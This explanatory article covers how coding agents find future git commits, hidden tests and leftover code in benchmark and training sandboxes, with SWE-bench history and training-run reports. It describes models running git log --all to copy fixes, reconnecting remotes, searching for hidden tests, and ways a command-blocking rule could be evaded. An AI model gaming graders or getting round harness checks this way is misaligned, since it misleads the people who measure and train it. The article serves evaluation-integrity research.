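# How coding agents recover hidden tests and reference fixes from their sandboxes

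## How a coding task is built from a fixed bug, and where its answer can survive

A coding agent is a large language model that can use tools to open files, run shell commands and edit a software project over many steps. The harness is the program that runs the agent, gives it those tools and passes its finished work to a grader. Companies and universities test these agents largely on real bugs from open-source software, and also train them on such bugs. Human developers fixed these bugs months or years ago, so the grader can use the developers' own tests to check whether the agent's repair works, without anyone having to read the code.

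When a coding task is built from a fixed bug, a correct answer already exists, usually in the history of the project the task came from. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that starts from a packaged file system called the container image. If the developers' fix, or the tests that check it, remain in that image or on a website the sandbox can reach, the agent can look them up and get full marks without working out the repair. Agents have done this both in benchmarks and in training. How they do it depends partly on how people build the tasks and what the version-control program git keeps.

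### From a merged fix to a graded task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for building these tasks. It started from about 90,000 pull requests in twelve popular Python projects hosted on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *SWE-bench* kept the pull requests that had been merged, resolved a reported issue, and changed the project's test files. It required test changes because contributors who fix a bug often add tests to show that the bug is gone, and those tests can then serve as the task's grader.

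A script splits each remaining pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch, which supplies the hidden tests. All other changes become the reference fix, or gold patch. The base commit is the saved state of the project that the pull request originally applied to, so it still contains the bug. The script builds the problem statement from the issue's title and description, plus any comments made before the pull request's first commit. It leaves out later comments because they might give away the solution.

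The builders then test each candidate task. They install the project at the base commit, add the test patch and run the tests, then add the reference fix and run them again. They drop the task unless at least one test goes from failing to passing. Tests that pass both times stay in the grader to check that the agent hasn't broken something else. Of the original 90,000 pull requests, 2,294 became tasks. The average reference fix changes only about 33 lines in a codebase of about 438,000.

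Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examine a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers had checked. The agent receives only the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the merge. The reference fix, the test patch and the list of tests that must pass are reserved for grading. After the agent finishes, the harness runs those tests on its work. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that pass.

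The builders withhold the tests and the fix only in the sense that they don't hand them over. Both are still in the project's public history. A repository's owners can rewrite that history, and a base commit might then vanish, so Jimenez and colleagues made a mirror of each repository with its original commits, branches and tags. This did no harm in 2023, because the models in that first study had no shell to run git commands. They received the issue and some retrieved files as a prompt and wrote back a patch.

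The same package also works for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the well-rewarded attempts more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual parts of a training task as a repository snapshot, an issue description and a hidden test suite, with a reward for passing the tests. A benchmark item has the same parts, and the only difference is that an evaluator adds the result to a score instead of using it to change the model.

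Training needs far more of these tasks than a benchmark does. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a Chinese model of that name, describes more than 10,000 environments built from pairs of issues and pull requests, taken from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another model, describes giving the agent up to 200 turns in a sandbox and then running the repository's test suite to check whether the right tests had changed from failing to passing. Software now does most of the work of building tasks. The pipeline in *SWE-Factory* (2025), which serves both training and evaluation, used a small OpenAI model to turn 671 issues into 269 valid tasks at an average cost of $0.045 each. At that price, developers are unlikely to search every sandbox by hand for traces of the answer.

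A pipeline can also produce a valid task that leaks the fix. The trial run checks that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it, but not whether the agent could have read the fix.

### What git keeps

Git stores a repository as a collection of objects, each with an identifier computed from its content. There are four types of object. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree represents a directory and maps names to blobs or other trees. A commit points to one tree, which is a snapshot of the whole project, and records an author, a message and the identifiers of its parent commits. A tag object attaches a name and a message to a commit. When someone asks for the patch that a commit introduced, git compares the commit's snapshot with its parent's rather than reading a stored patch.

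A git commit contains the identifier of its parent but nothing about its children, so an agent following these links from the base commit can reach only earlier commits. To reach the fix, it needs a starting point at or after the fix. Most of the git leaks in question occur because the builder overlooked such a starting point.

A git ref is a named pointer to a commit. A branch is a ref that moves forward as commits are added, while a tag normally stays fixed and often marks a release. A remote-tracking branch, such as `origin/main`, records where a branch stood on the server when the local copy last contacted it. Git also keeps a reflog, a local record of the commits a ref has pointed to. If no ref leads to an object, directly or through a chain of parents, the object is unreachable, but it stays in the object store until git removes it in a separate cleanup step.

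Take a project with four commits:

```
A ---- B ---- C ---- D   (tag v2.1)
      base   fix
```

B is the base commit, C is the merged fix with its tests, and D is a later commit that the developers released as version 2.1. When someone building a task clones the project today, the local branch `main`, the remote-tracking branch `origin/main` and the tag `v2.1` all point to D.

**Hard reset.** The builder runs `git reset --hard B`, which moves `main` back to B and restores the files to their state at B. An ordinary `git log` now lists only B and A. But `git log --all`, which starts from every ref, still lists D and C, because `origin/main` and `v2.1` haven't moved. Running `git show` on C then prints the fix and the tests. Inspecting the project's files would not reveal the problem. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared the public containers of SWE-Bench Pro,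 a later benchmark, with cleaned ones and found that the working files were identical and the leak was entirely in the history.

**Removing the remote.** The builder may then run `git remote remove origin` to cut the repository's link to the server. According to the Git manual, this deletes the remote-tracking branches and the settings for that remote. The manual doesn't list tags among the things deleted, so `v2.1` still points to D, and D's parent is still C. This is easy to miss because the command sounds as though it removes everything that came from the server.

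After the `v2.1` tag is also deleted, `git log --all` shows only A and B. But the reflog still records that `main` was at D before the reset, and `git reflog` prints D's identifier. Git also saves the pre-reset position as `ORIG_HEAD`. C is D's parent, so an agent that finds D can also reach C. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if they can't be reached from the current branch tip. That is long enough for an agent that starts work soon after the image is built to find them.

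**Expiring the reflog.** The builder can empty the reflog immediately with `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`, and delete `ORIG_HEAD` too. No name or log entry then leads to C or D, but their objects are still in the store, and git has tools for recovering work lost by accident. An example in the Git handbook resets a branch from the fifth commit to the third, finds the two lost commits through the reflog, then deletes the logs and finds the commits again with `git fsck`, a command that checks the object store for damage. In the A–B–C–D repository, `git fsck` would report D as a "dangling" commit, one that nothing else points to, and D would again lead to C. An agent could also use `git cat-file` to list every object in the store, which requires no starting point.

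**Pruning.** Only this step deletes the answer. Plain `git gc`, git's clean-up command, is not enough on a fresh image because it keeps unreachable objects less than two weeks old, so the builder has to run `git gc --prune=now`. According to the Git manual, the command keeps anything that a branch, a tag, a remote-tracking branch, a reflog or the index (git's list of files for the next commit) still refers to, so if the builder prunes before deleting the tag, C stays on the disk.

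After a successful prune, git has no copy of C. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) in effect tests for this state by checking that the repository is at the base commit, that it has no refs beyond its one branch, and that `git fsck` finds nothing unreachable. Benchmark builders can also avoid downloading the later commits. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark about replacing vulnerable software libraries, cloned each repository at depth 1, so each clone contained a single commit and no remote, refs or tags.

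According to LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025), the standard images for SWE-bench Verified took up 240 GiB, largely because each of the 500 tasks had its own near-identical copy of a repository. Builders could save much of that space by cloning the latest state of each project once and checking out the right commit for each task, but this would leave future commits in the history. LogicStar, a company that builds coding agents, rejected the idea because agents had already found and used such commits.

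### Places outside the repository

An answer can survive in the image even when the git history is clean. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) lists what its builders remove from an image before they publish it, including compiled files, installed copies of the project, package manager caches, hidden test suites, the reference patch and temporary reports. Gui compiled a similar list by recording where agents looked. The table combines these places with the ones from the git example.

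| Place | What may survive there | Could it expose the fix? | Could it expose the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refs (branches, remote-tracking branches, tags) | Future commits, which ordinary git commands list | Yes | Yes |
| Reflog and `ORIG_HEAD` | The identifier of a future commit | Yes, while the objects remain | Yes, while the objects remain |
| Unreachable objects | Future commits without a name | Yes, until someone prunes them | Yes, until someone prunes them |
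| Installed copies | A newer release of the same project, as source or compiled code | Yes, if the release came after the fix | Only if the release includes its tests |
| Package caches | Archives that pip, npm or Maven downloaded earlier | Yes, if the version came after the fix | Sometimes; source archives often include tests |
| Leftover files | Patch files, test reports, configuration files, a second clone in `/tmp` | Yes | Yes |
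| Earlier image layers | Files that the builder deleted in a later layer | Yes, to anyone who can open the image itself | Yes, on the same condition |
| Network | GitHub, sites that mirror it, package registries | Yes | Yes |

In a bug-fixing task, an installed copy of the package doesn't reveal the fix if its version matches the base commit, because it contains the same bug. It can reveal the answer if the installer has fetched a newer release, or if the task is to rebuild code that the task's builders removed. The packages in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* are an example of the second case, where even the old release contains the answer. Image layers are a weaker route than the others. A container image is a stack of file-system changes, so deleting a file in an upper layer hides it without erasing it from the layer below, but a program inside the running container can normally read only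 the combined result. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* flattens its images anyway, so that nobody can recover deleted files from lower layers.

Network access can also be partial. Many tasks require the agent to install something, so the sandbox needs access to a package registry, a public server from which tools such as pip download libraries. In *VulnBump* the sandbox can reach the registries but not GitHub or several sites that serve copies of GitHub's files. This blocks the direct route to a project's latest code, but a registry may still offer a later release of the project under repair, including its source code.

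Reading the tests can help an agent a lot even without seeing the fix, because it can learn which function names, outputs and error messages the grader will accept. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a run on SWE-bench Verified in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 searched the git log for a string related to the tests and found a future commit that changed the relevant test logic. CAISI found no case in which that model had read the official solution to its own issue. A search for copied fixes would therefore have missed this run, even though the agent had used the log to learn something engineers could not have known at the time of the bug.

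### Looking up, remembering and tampering

All of these are cases of runtime leakage, in which the agent obtains the answer from its environment during the attempt. An agent can also pass a task without solving it by exploiting the grader. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish the two as "solution contamination" and "grader gaming". They estimate that in CAISI's logs for SWE-bench Verified, solution contamination succeeded in at least 0.1% of runs and grader gaming in at least 0.2%.

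Grader tampering in the strict sense means changing the thing that decides the score. CAISI saw several models edit the test files, but this had no effect because the harness restored the originals before grading. Grader gaming is broader and includes code that passes the tests but isn't an acceptable fix. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail, and it commented out the assertion. A reviewer would see that something was wrong with that patch, but might find nothing wrong with one that an agent had copied from the future commit, because it is the developers' own fix and a good one. The evidence of leakage is in the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did, and may not appear in the finished code.

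Memorisation leaves even less to find, because the model recalls the answer from its training data and looks nothing up. The clearest evidence that this happens is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which tested models that had no repository to search. Given a task's identifier and a fragment of its description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the reference fix for a bug in Django, a Python web framework. All the frontier models in the study could reproduce a fix or details of a problem statement for at least some tasks. Pruning git objects doesn't prevent this, but using newer tasks helps, and Jimenez and colleagues suggested in 2023 that evaluators could use issues from after a model's training date. However, a new task leaks its answer just as easily as an old one if its future commits are still in the image.

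Leakage is harder to distinguish from honest work, and people who study it draw the line in different places. CAISI asks whether the agent reached information beyond what the evaluation intended. Gui considers what the agent was trying to do. He counts `git log --all` as ordinary engineering even when it happens to show later commits, and he excuses agents that listed installed packages while repairing a build failure, since any engineer would do the same. That seems fair to the agent, but its purpose makes little difference to the score, because a model that finds the fix by accident has still seen it.

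An agent can also use both memory and lookup in a single run. In one of Gui's runs, a GLM model was fixing a bug in a video decoder in FFmpeg, a media-processing project. It recalled that the project had since fixed the bug and tried to download the current source file, but the network was closed. It then searched the repository for later commits, found none, and worked out a fix from the code it had.

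## From the first SWE-bench images to the discovery of readable future commits, 2023 to September 2025

The SWE-bench team knew that git history could reveal a task's solution. When they moved from models without a shell to agents that could run commands in a container, they added `git remote remove origin` to the setup script to keep the agents from seeing newer commits. They believed this was enough until September 2025.

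### What the first protection left in place

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published a registry of ready-made SWE-bench images and included the setup script for one Django task. The script clones the whole repository from GitHub, resets it to the base commit, removes the remote and installs the project. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch's page on how it runs the benchmark, lists version 2.1.0 of the SWE-bench software as the one behind its images, so the line that removes the remote is at least as old as that version.

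These steps leave the release tags in place. If a project tags its releases, a fix merged years ago usually has several tagged releases after it, so an agent in such a container could find the fix with `git log --all`, without recovering any lost data.

In Epoch's Django example, git history accounted for 291 MB of the 330 MB in the task's own layer of the image. Deleting the whole `.git` directory would have saved most of that space and closed the leak. But developers use history to find out when and why a line changed, and Epoch's engineer thought a model should have the same record of the past as a human would. The builder therefore has to remove the future commits and keep the past ones. It is easy to believe this has worked when it hasn't, because a plain `git log` in one of these containers lists only old commits.

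### Solutions in the issue text

An earlier audit had found leaked answers in SWE-bench's task descriptions. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined patches that GPT-4 had written through SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model work with shell commands. This combination topped the public leaderboard at the time, and its results file listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks as resolved. They kept the 251 patches whose logs showed that every test had passed, and three of them compared each patch with the reference fix.

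For 82 of the 251 patches (32.67%), the issue report or the comments under it already gave the solution. One report about SymPy, a Python library for algebra, contained the exact code that fixed the bug. The paper judged that another 78 patches were wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the developers' fix, and had passed only because the tests were weak. It accepted the remaining 91 as correct.

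The paper gives GPT-4's corrected resolve rate, down from 12.47%, as 3.97% (91 of 2,294) in some places and 5.49% in another. The higher figure subtracts only the 160 suspicious patches from the original 286, so it counts as correct 35 patches that had been set aside because they couldn't be confirmed from the logs. The lower figure excludes those 35, which fits the audit's own rules better.

The 32.67% figure probably overstates how often GPT-4 could read the solution. Aleithan and colleagues assumed that models receive the issue's comments as well as its description. The dataset stores the early comments in a separate field, and SWE-bench's maintainers have said that leaderboard entries may not use it. An agent that followed this rule never saw solutions that appeared only in comments. This doesn't affect the SymPy case, where the code is in the description itself.

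Two of the paper's examples of bad patches also look mistaken. In one, the model reversed `self.dict.keys()` where the developers had reversed `self.dict`, and the paper says the outputs differ. They are the same in Python, because iterating over a dictionary yields its keys. In the other, the paper faults the model for leaving out a block of error handling that was already in the file and that the developers had only indented. These errors concern the weak-test count, not the leak count, but the same people produced both by the same kind of comparison.

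They then built a new dataset, SWE-Bench+, from issues filed between November 2023 and August 2024, and excluded any whose report or comments gave the answer. GPT-4 with SWE-agent resolved 0.55% of these. That is a large drop, but the new tasks may simply be harder. A simpler system, which used GPT-3.5 and retrieved files instead of exploring the repository, rose from 0.17% on the old leaderboard to 0.55% on the new tasks.

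The human review behind SWE-bench Verified did not remove this leak. Annotators checked for underspecified issues and for tests that rejected valid fixes, and neither check catches an issue that contains the solution. Aleithan and colleagues found solutions in the report or discussion for 37 of the 112 Verified tasks that GPT-4 had passed. Two years later, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, still found Verified issues that described the reference fix verbatim, including the files to change. They call this "arguably allowable", which seems right because people who report bugs often suggest a fix, but it makes the task trivial.

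If the issue text contains the solution, every model that attempts the task receives it, and cleaning the git history doesn't remove it. The git leak helps only an agent that looks through the history, so it could remain in the images for a long time without affecting anyone's score.

### The July 2025 warning

The engineer who built Epoch's registry came across the git problem while shrinking the images. He reduced the images for all of SWE-bench from 684 GiB to 67 GiB, partly by moving the clone into a layer that many tasks could share, which meant looking closely at what the clone contained.

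He noted that a model should not have access to history from after the fix, and that `git reset --hard` and `git remote remove origin` might not prevent that access. He said a "sophisticated cheating model" could check out a tag for a later release or find dangling commits with `git fsck --lost-found`.

He left the history in because the registry was supposed to offer the same images that the original scripts would produce, only smaller, so that their results would be comparable. He also thought the leak was unlikely to be a problem yet, though it might become one with future models. He reported running times for three models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he may well have been right about that generation. But Anthropic had released Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, two months before he wrote.

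### Claude 4 Sonnet and pytest-6202

In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, opened issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub repository. He reported that agents could see the future state of the projects they were repairing, and that some had used it. His evidence included a run by Claude 4 Sonnet on the task pytest-6202.

The task comes from a bug that a user reported in 2019. Pytest, a tool for running Python tests, was dropping a dot from some test names in its reports. The agent's working files were at version 5.2.4, from before the fix, but the git history in the container continued to a 2024 release, so the agent could access more than four years of later development.

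Claude ran `git log --all` and found the commit that fixed the bug. It wrote that the issue was "a real bug that was already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest". It reasoned that the working copy, version 5.2.4, needed the same fix, and applied it.

The model did not hide this. Some developers who read the transcript thought it had acted sensibly, since a good engineer checks whether a newer release has already solved a problem. That is a fair defence of the behaviour, but it doesn't justify the score, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can do what the developers who fixed pytest in 2019 did, and they had no future commit to consult.

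One obvious remedy is to delete the tags for later releases. This fails for a reason that has to do with how git stores them. Git has two kinds of tag. A lightweight tag is only a name that points to a commit. An annotated tag, which many projects use for releases, is a name that points to a separate tag object, which in turn points to the commit. In a repository where C is the fix and D is a later commit released as version 2.1, the chain looks like this:

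```
name "v2.1"  ->  tag object  ->  D  ->  C (fix)  ->  B (base)
```

The command `git tag -d v2.1` deletes the name `v2.1`, but the tag object stays in the object store and still points to D. If the reflog is empty too, `git fsck` will report a "dangling tag", and an agent that prints this object gets the identifier of D, from which it can walk back to C. Git doesn't list D as a dangling commit, because the tag object points to it. A builder who deletes the tags and then checks only for dangling commits would wrongly conclude that the repository was clean.

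### Two repairs

A member of the SWE-bench team called the leak "a classic bug". The team had code for hiding future history and had wrongly believed it was sufficient. The first fix, pull request 471, removes the tags that lead past the base commit, empties the reflog and prunes unreferenced objects, while leaving the earlier history for the agent to read. The team built new containers with this fix, and the maintainers followed it with pull request 533 in early 2026.

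A change to the build script doesn't affect images people have already downloaded or copies other groups have built. Epoch AI still uses its original build, but it now deletes the later history each time it starts a container, and it gives the agent no network access. According to *Arctic-SWE* (October 2026), a report on training coding agents, the images for SWE-bench Verified now ship without future history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses, used image-building code that applied the repair only to Python repositories and left the later commits in all the others.

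Neither pull request could change the scores already on the leaderboard. Whether those scores were still valid depended on how often agents had done what Claude did.

### The dispute over scale

One maintainer wrote that the leak had touched only "a tiny fraction" of agents, and few of the runs by those agents, so the overall picture and the trends still held. Another said that the team had read many trajectories and that only recent models seemed to use the leak, perhaps because they had learned reward hacking late in training.

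A critic replied by quoting the team's own comments on Kahn's report, where the maintainers had said that they had made only "a quick preliminary search" and had no method for automatically checking existing trajectories. The critic asked whether anyone had since confirmed the "tiny fraction" claim, but added that it was probably true.

The later counts are small. Hamin and Edelman's minimum of 0.1% of runs, from CAISI's logs, equals about one run in every two passes through the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. DebugML, a research group that searches agent trajectories for cheating, found six traces in which an agent used git history. Both figures support the maintainers, but they are minimums because they count only the cases the auditors found.

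Establishing a rate that low takes more reading than a preliminary search can provide. Mohl and colleagues worked out how many transcripts an auditor must check, without finding a single violation, before ruling out a rate of 5% or more. They arrive at about 75 if people do the reading and catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if an automatic scanner does it and catches half. These numbers match a standard approximation for 95% confidence:

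n ≈ 3 / (p × s)

Here n is the number of transcripts, p is the violation rate to rule out, and s is the share of violations that the reader catches. For a rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 3,750 transcripts for the human readers and 6,000 for the scanner, or twelve complete runs of SWE-bench Verified.

The team could not automate this job in 2025, and it was still hard to automate in 2026. Mohl and colleagues had language models read transcripts from several benchmarks and look for cases in which the agent had obtained the answer. Measured against human graders, GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the violations and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean transcripts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. If 10 runs in 10,000 contained a real lookup, GPT-5.4 would find 7 of them and raise roughly 1,600 false alarms, and Sonnet would find 4 and raise roughly 500. This calculation somewhat overstates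 the false alarms, because many of those in the study came from a hacking benchmark in which agents are supposed to hunt for secrets. Even so, a person would have to read hundreds of transcripts to confirm a handful of cases.

A narrower check, for future commits only, can be more exact. Searching the logs for git commands isn't enough, because agents look at old history for ordinary reasons. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, has rules for telling the two apart:

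| What the auditor sees in the log | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| `git show HEAD:<file>` | The file as it stands at the base commit, so nothing hidden |
| `git show <commit>^:<file>` | The file as it was before that commit, which the rules count as the past |
| `git diff` between two tags no newer than the base version | The past |
| A commit that a plain `git log`, without `--all`, also lists | The past |
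| A commit made after the base that cites the same issue and changes the same files as the reference fix | The answer |

The rules rank the issue number last among the tests because it misleads people. In SWE-bench, the number in a Django task's name is that of a GitHub pull request, while Django's commit messages cite tickets from the project's own tracker, so a match or mismatch may mean nothing. Text from the reference fix in an agent's log can also mislead. The developers may only have moved or indented code that was already in the project, in which case the agent has seen nothing it shouldn't. *SWE-Bench+* made much the same mistake with the indented Django code.

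Most of these tests need only the repository and the base commit, so a program could have applied them to the old trajectories. The critics therefore had good reason to ask for more than a quick search.

In a November 2025 post on the SWE-bench site, John Yang, one of the benchmark's creators, compared the patches in every submission to Verified and Lite, a 300-task subset, with the reference fixes. His script removes comments and ignores files that the reference fix doesn't change. It counts a match if every changed block of the reference fix appears word for word in the agent's patch.

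On Verified, the average submission matched the reference fix on 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 out of 500, and the highest matched on 13%. These figures exclude one entry, Honeycomb, whose 78.7% match rate came from an upload mistake. Its file contained 2,236 predictions meant for the full benchmark, and the extra ones seem to have included the reference fixes by accident. Only 16 of its patches for the 500 Verified tasks matched.

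This rules out wholesale copying by any agent on the Verified leaderboard, but it is much weaker evidence about the git leak. Some reference fixes are only a line or two long, and two competent programmers will often write the same line. A model that memorized the fix in training will also match it. The 6.7% includes these cases along with any copying from git, and Yang's script can't separate them because it checks only the finished patch, not the trajectory. The script can also miss a copied fix, since the block no longer matches if the agent renames a variable or makes another change a line away.

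The threshold is also lenient. Yang wrote that the team would ask for an explanation when a submission matched on more than 20% of tasks, or 100 of 500. An agent that produced the average number of matches without copying could then copy 60 more fixes verbatim from git and still not reach the threshold. Those copied fixes could raise its score by as much as 12 percentage points.

The claim that only recent models did this has held up better. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues examined GPT-4's patches, logs and trajectories, and none of the patterns they describe involves looking up a later commit. This evidence is weak because they weren't searching for that, but it agrees with the team's own reading. The confirmed cases start with the models of 2025 and continue after the repair. In their 2026 audit, Mohl and colleagues found a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the developers' patch for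 a Django bug in the git history and implemented it without working out its own fix.

Scores on the benchmark kept rising. On 1 September 2026 the best result in Vals AI's public ranking, *SWE-bench Verified*, was 97.0%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated. A leak that affects one run in a thousand can't explain a rise of that size, but it could still change the order at the top, where the second-placed model scored 96.4%, three tasks fewer than the first.

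But if recent models are the ones that look at later commits, the fraction may not stay tiny as older models drop out of use. *Claw-SWE-Bench* compared eight 2026 models on 300 tasks before and after a clean-up of the non-Python containers that still had their later commits. None scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points, or 24 tasks. *Arctic-SWE* also supports the maintainers' guess about post-training. It describes a small model that, over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, came to look past the base commit in nearly all its attempts.

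## Training runs that learned to look up the fix, 2025 and 2026

The small model in *Arctic-SWE* is one of several that learned during reinforcement learning to look for the fix. In 2026, Xiaomi, Alibaba, Poolside, Huawei and Z.ai reported similar behaviour in their own training runs. Most of these developers were trying to build a better coding model, not to study cheating, and they often gave the subject a page or less. Only some of their reports show how often agents looked up the answer.

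### Training on images that still contained the fix

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, ran the simplest experiment, which it describes in a short appendix on the SWE-bench leak in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The report is about one of Xiaomi's own language models, but for this experiment the team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning in images that still held the future commits. They counted phrases in its rollouts that suggest a lookup, such as `git log --all`. The report charts the model's tendency to hack its reward during training, but the text gives no numbers. The experiment probably took place in 2025, since the report came out in January 2026.

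Counting phrases is easy because nobody has to read the transcripts, but it measures attempts to find the fix rather than successes. An agent that runs `git log --all` may not go on to open the fix, and an agent can also reach the fix with a command that isn't being counted. If transcripts get longer during training, the count of any common command will also rise unless someone corrects for length.

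Xiaomi then switched to the newest official SWE-bench images for evaluation and applied the same clean-up to the training images it had built. It says in the appendix that it repeatedly confirmed that MiMo-V2-Flash does not hack its reward, but doesn't describe how it checked.

Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found its leak because a score looked too good. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a training run for the company's Laguna M.1 model gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. This brought its score to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The three writers don't say whether the gain was 20 percentage points, from about 44%, or a relative 20%, from about 53%.

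Laguna's gain on SWE-Bench Pro over the weekend did not show up on other benchmarks. This made the team suspicious, because a model that had become better at fixing bugs should have improved on those too. The team examined the SWE-Bench Pro images and found that nobody had pruned the git history.

In one transcript, the agent was working on a task from Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, that concerned a function called `ensure_type`. It searched the commit messages on every ref for that name, looking for what it called "a reference implementation". In three consecutive steps, it found a recent commit that addressed the problem, looked at a summary of the files changed, and printed the whole patch.

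Comparing benchmarks can reveal a leak only if some of them are clean. If all of them had leaked equally, Laguna's scores might have risen together, and the team could have mistaken the rise for progress. Poolside later found the same flaw in several other benchmarks, so this could have happened. A score can also jump on one benchmark without a leak, for example because new training data resembles its tasks. The mismatch in scores gave the team a reason to inspect the images and transcripts, where it found the proof.

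The team pruned everything outside the current branch, but agents kept looking for solutions, now on GitHub and elsewhere on the web. In an especially hack-prone version of the model, the behaviour decreased but didn't stop when the team added a line to the prompt that forbade copying from online solutions or from other branches, tags and logs. Adams and colleagues don't give Laguna's score on the repaired images, so it isn't clear how much of the weekend's gain was real. They also don't say whether the training sandboxes had the same leak as the test sandboxes. If they did, training directly rewarded the model for looking up fixes. Otherwise, the model brought a general habit of searching to a benchmark where searching happened to work.

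### Training after the builders had cleaned the history

Alibaba's Qwen team knew about the SWE-bench leak before it trained its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team trained several specialist models and then combined their skills in the released one. The team trained the software engineering specialist with reinforcement learning on tasks from real repositories, using both public datasets and its own pipeline. It removed the remotes, branches and tags from these repositories, citing the SWE-bench repair.

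Later in training, agents began trying to recover the missing history. Some used `git remote add` to reconnect the local repository to GitHub, and others tried to download the history again with `git clone` or `curl`. The team did not want to cut off the network, because agents also needed it to set up their environments, read documentation and install packages.

Instead it wrote a rule that checks each tool call for two things: a link to a repository, such as one on GitHub, and a keyword for network access, such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. If a call contains both, the harness blocks it and tells the agent which action is prohibited. For some typical commands, with `<link>` standing for the address of a project on GitHub, the rule works out like this:

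| Command | Repository link | Keyword | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git remote add origin <link>` | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| `curl <link>` | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| `pip install git+<link>` | Yes | Yes | Blocked, even if the agent needs the package |
| `git log --all` | No | Yes | Allowed |
| `pip download django` | No | No | Allowed, even if the package contains the fix |

The rule is crude, and its effect depends partly on details the report leaves out. If it matches parts of words, it blocks every call that contains a GitHub link, because "github" starts with "git". If it matches only whole words, an agent could download the linked page with a few lines of Python. An agent could also store the link in a file with one call and use it in the next, so neither call would need to contain both parts.

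The team inspected trajectories by hand and concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking. The report gives no rate of lookups before or after the rule, but two charts show the specialist's performance on SWE-bench Verified during training, one with the rule and one without. According to the caption, without the rule the agent learned to get the answer through various git commands as it became more capable, even though the remotes and future commits were gone.

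In the run with the rule, the average number of turns per attempt rose from 50 to 130. The team took this as a sign that the model had learned to work on problems for longer. That is plausible, because finding a bug takes longer than copying a fix. But the report gives no turn count for the run without the rule, so we can't tell how much of the increase the rule caused. The model may also have used some of the extra turns trying to get around the rule.

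The Qwen team wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had reported this behaviour before. A month earlier, *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on training coding agents, had described similar behaviour. Its model tried to get the reference fix with `git show` and `git log`. The harness intercepted these attempts and returned a warning, both while the model was learning from example transcripts and during reinforcement learning. *SWE-Master* describes the model as fetching the fix from the network, although both commands normally read only the local repository.

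The developers later lifted the restriction on git commands, and the trained model's score fell slightly. They reasoned that the model had never practised this kind of lookup, so its attempts succeeded less often than ordinary debugging. That may be right, and it would support blocking lookups from the start of training. However, the small drop could also be due to chance, and `git log` would not help a model if the images contained no future commits.

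The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, ran into the problem while training GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder, the model downloaded solution code from GitHub with `curl` and searched the file system for hidden evaluation files. It also chained commands to find the hidden test cases and feed them into a script that produced a solution. Pruning the git history would not prevent this last method, because the tests were on the disk and the model could work backwards from them.

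GLM-5.2 tried to find hidden tests or reference fixes more often than the version before it, which is consistent with the Qwen team's remark that lookups increased with capability. Z.ai responded with a rule-based filter for suspicious actions, followed by a language-model judge. Such a judge can recognise a search for test files that contains no link or telltale keyword, but it takes more compute than a rule and can both miss real lookups and flag legitimate actions.

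### How often a lookup earned the reward

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest count of how much reward came from copied answers. The team, from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of task at once. These included bug fixing in the style of SWE-bench and CodeWorld tasks, which ask the agent to build a whole feature from a written specification. A CodeWorld attempt earns a reward of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

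CodeWorld tasks are so hard that 2,566 of the 3,122 new ones Zhang and colleagues screened were never solved in eight attempts. But some sandboxes still contained the finished feature, for example in `build/lib`, where Python's packaging tools leave a copy of a project's code. In one early run, the model copied code from places like this in 12.33% of all its CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

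These two percentages are enough to work out how much copying helped. Suppose the model made 10,000 attempts and 2,000 of them earned the reward. Then 1,233 attempts involved copying, and 857 of those succeeded, or about 70%. Of the other 8,767 attempts, 1,143 succeeded, or about 13%. The number 2,000 is only an assumption, but the ratio between the two success rates doesn't depend on it:

(0.4284 / 0.1233) ÷ (0.5716 / 0.8767) ≈ 5.3

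Attempts that copied existing code earned the reward about 5.3 times as often as attempts that didn't. Copying may not explain the whole difference, since the tasks with leftover code could have been easier. Still, well over a third of the successes that training reinforced in this environment involved copying.

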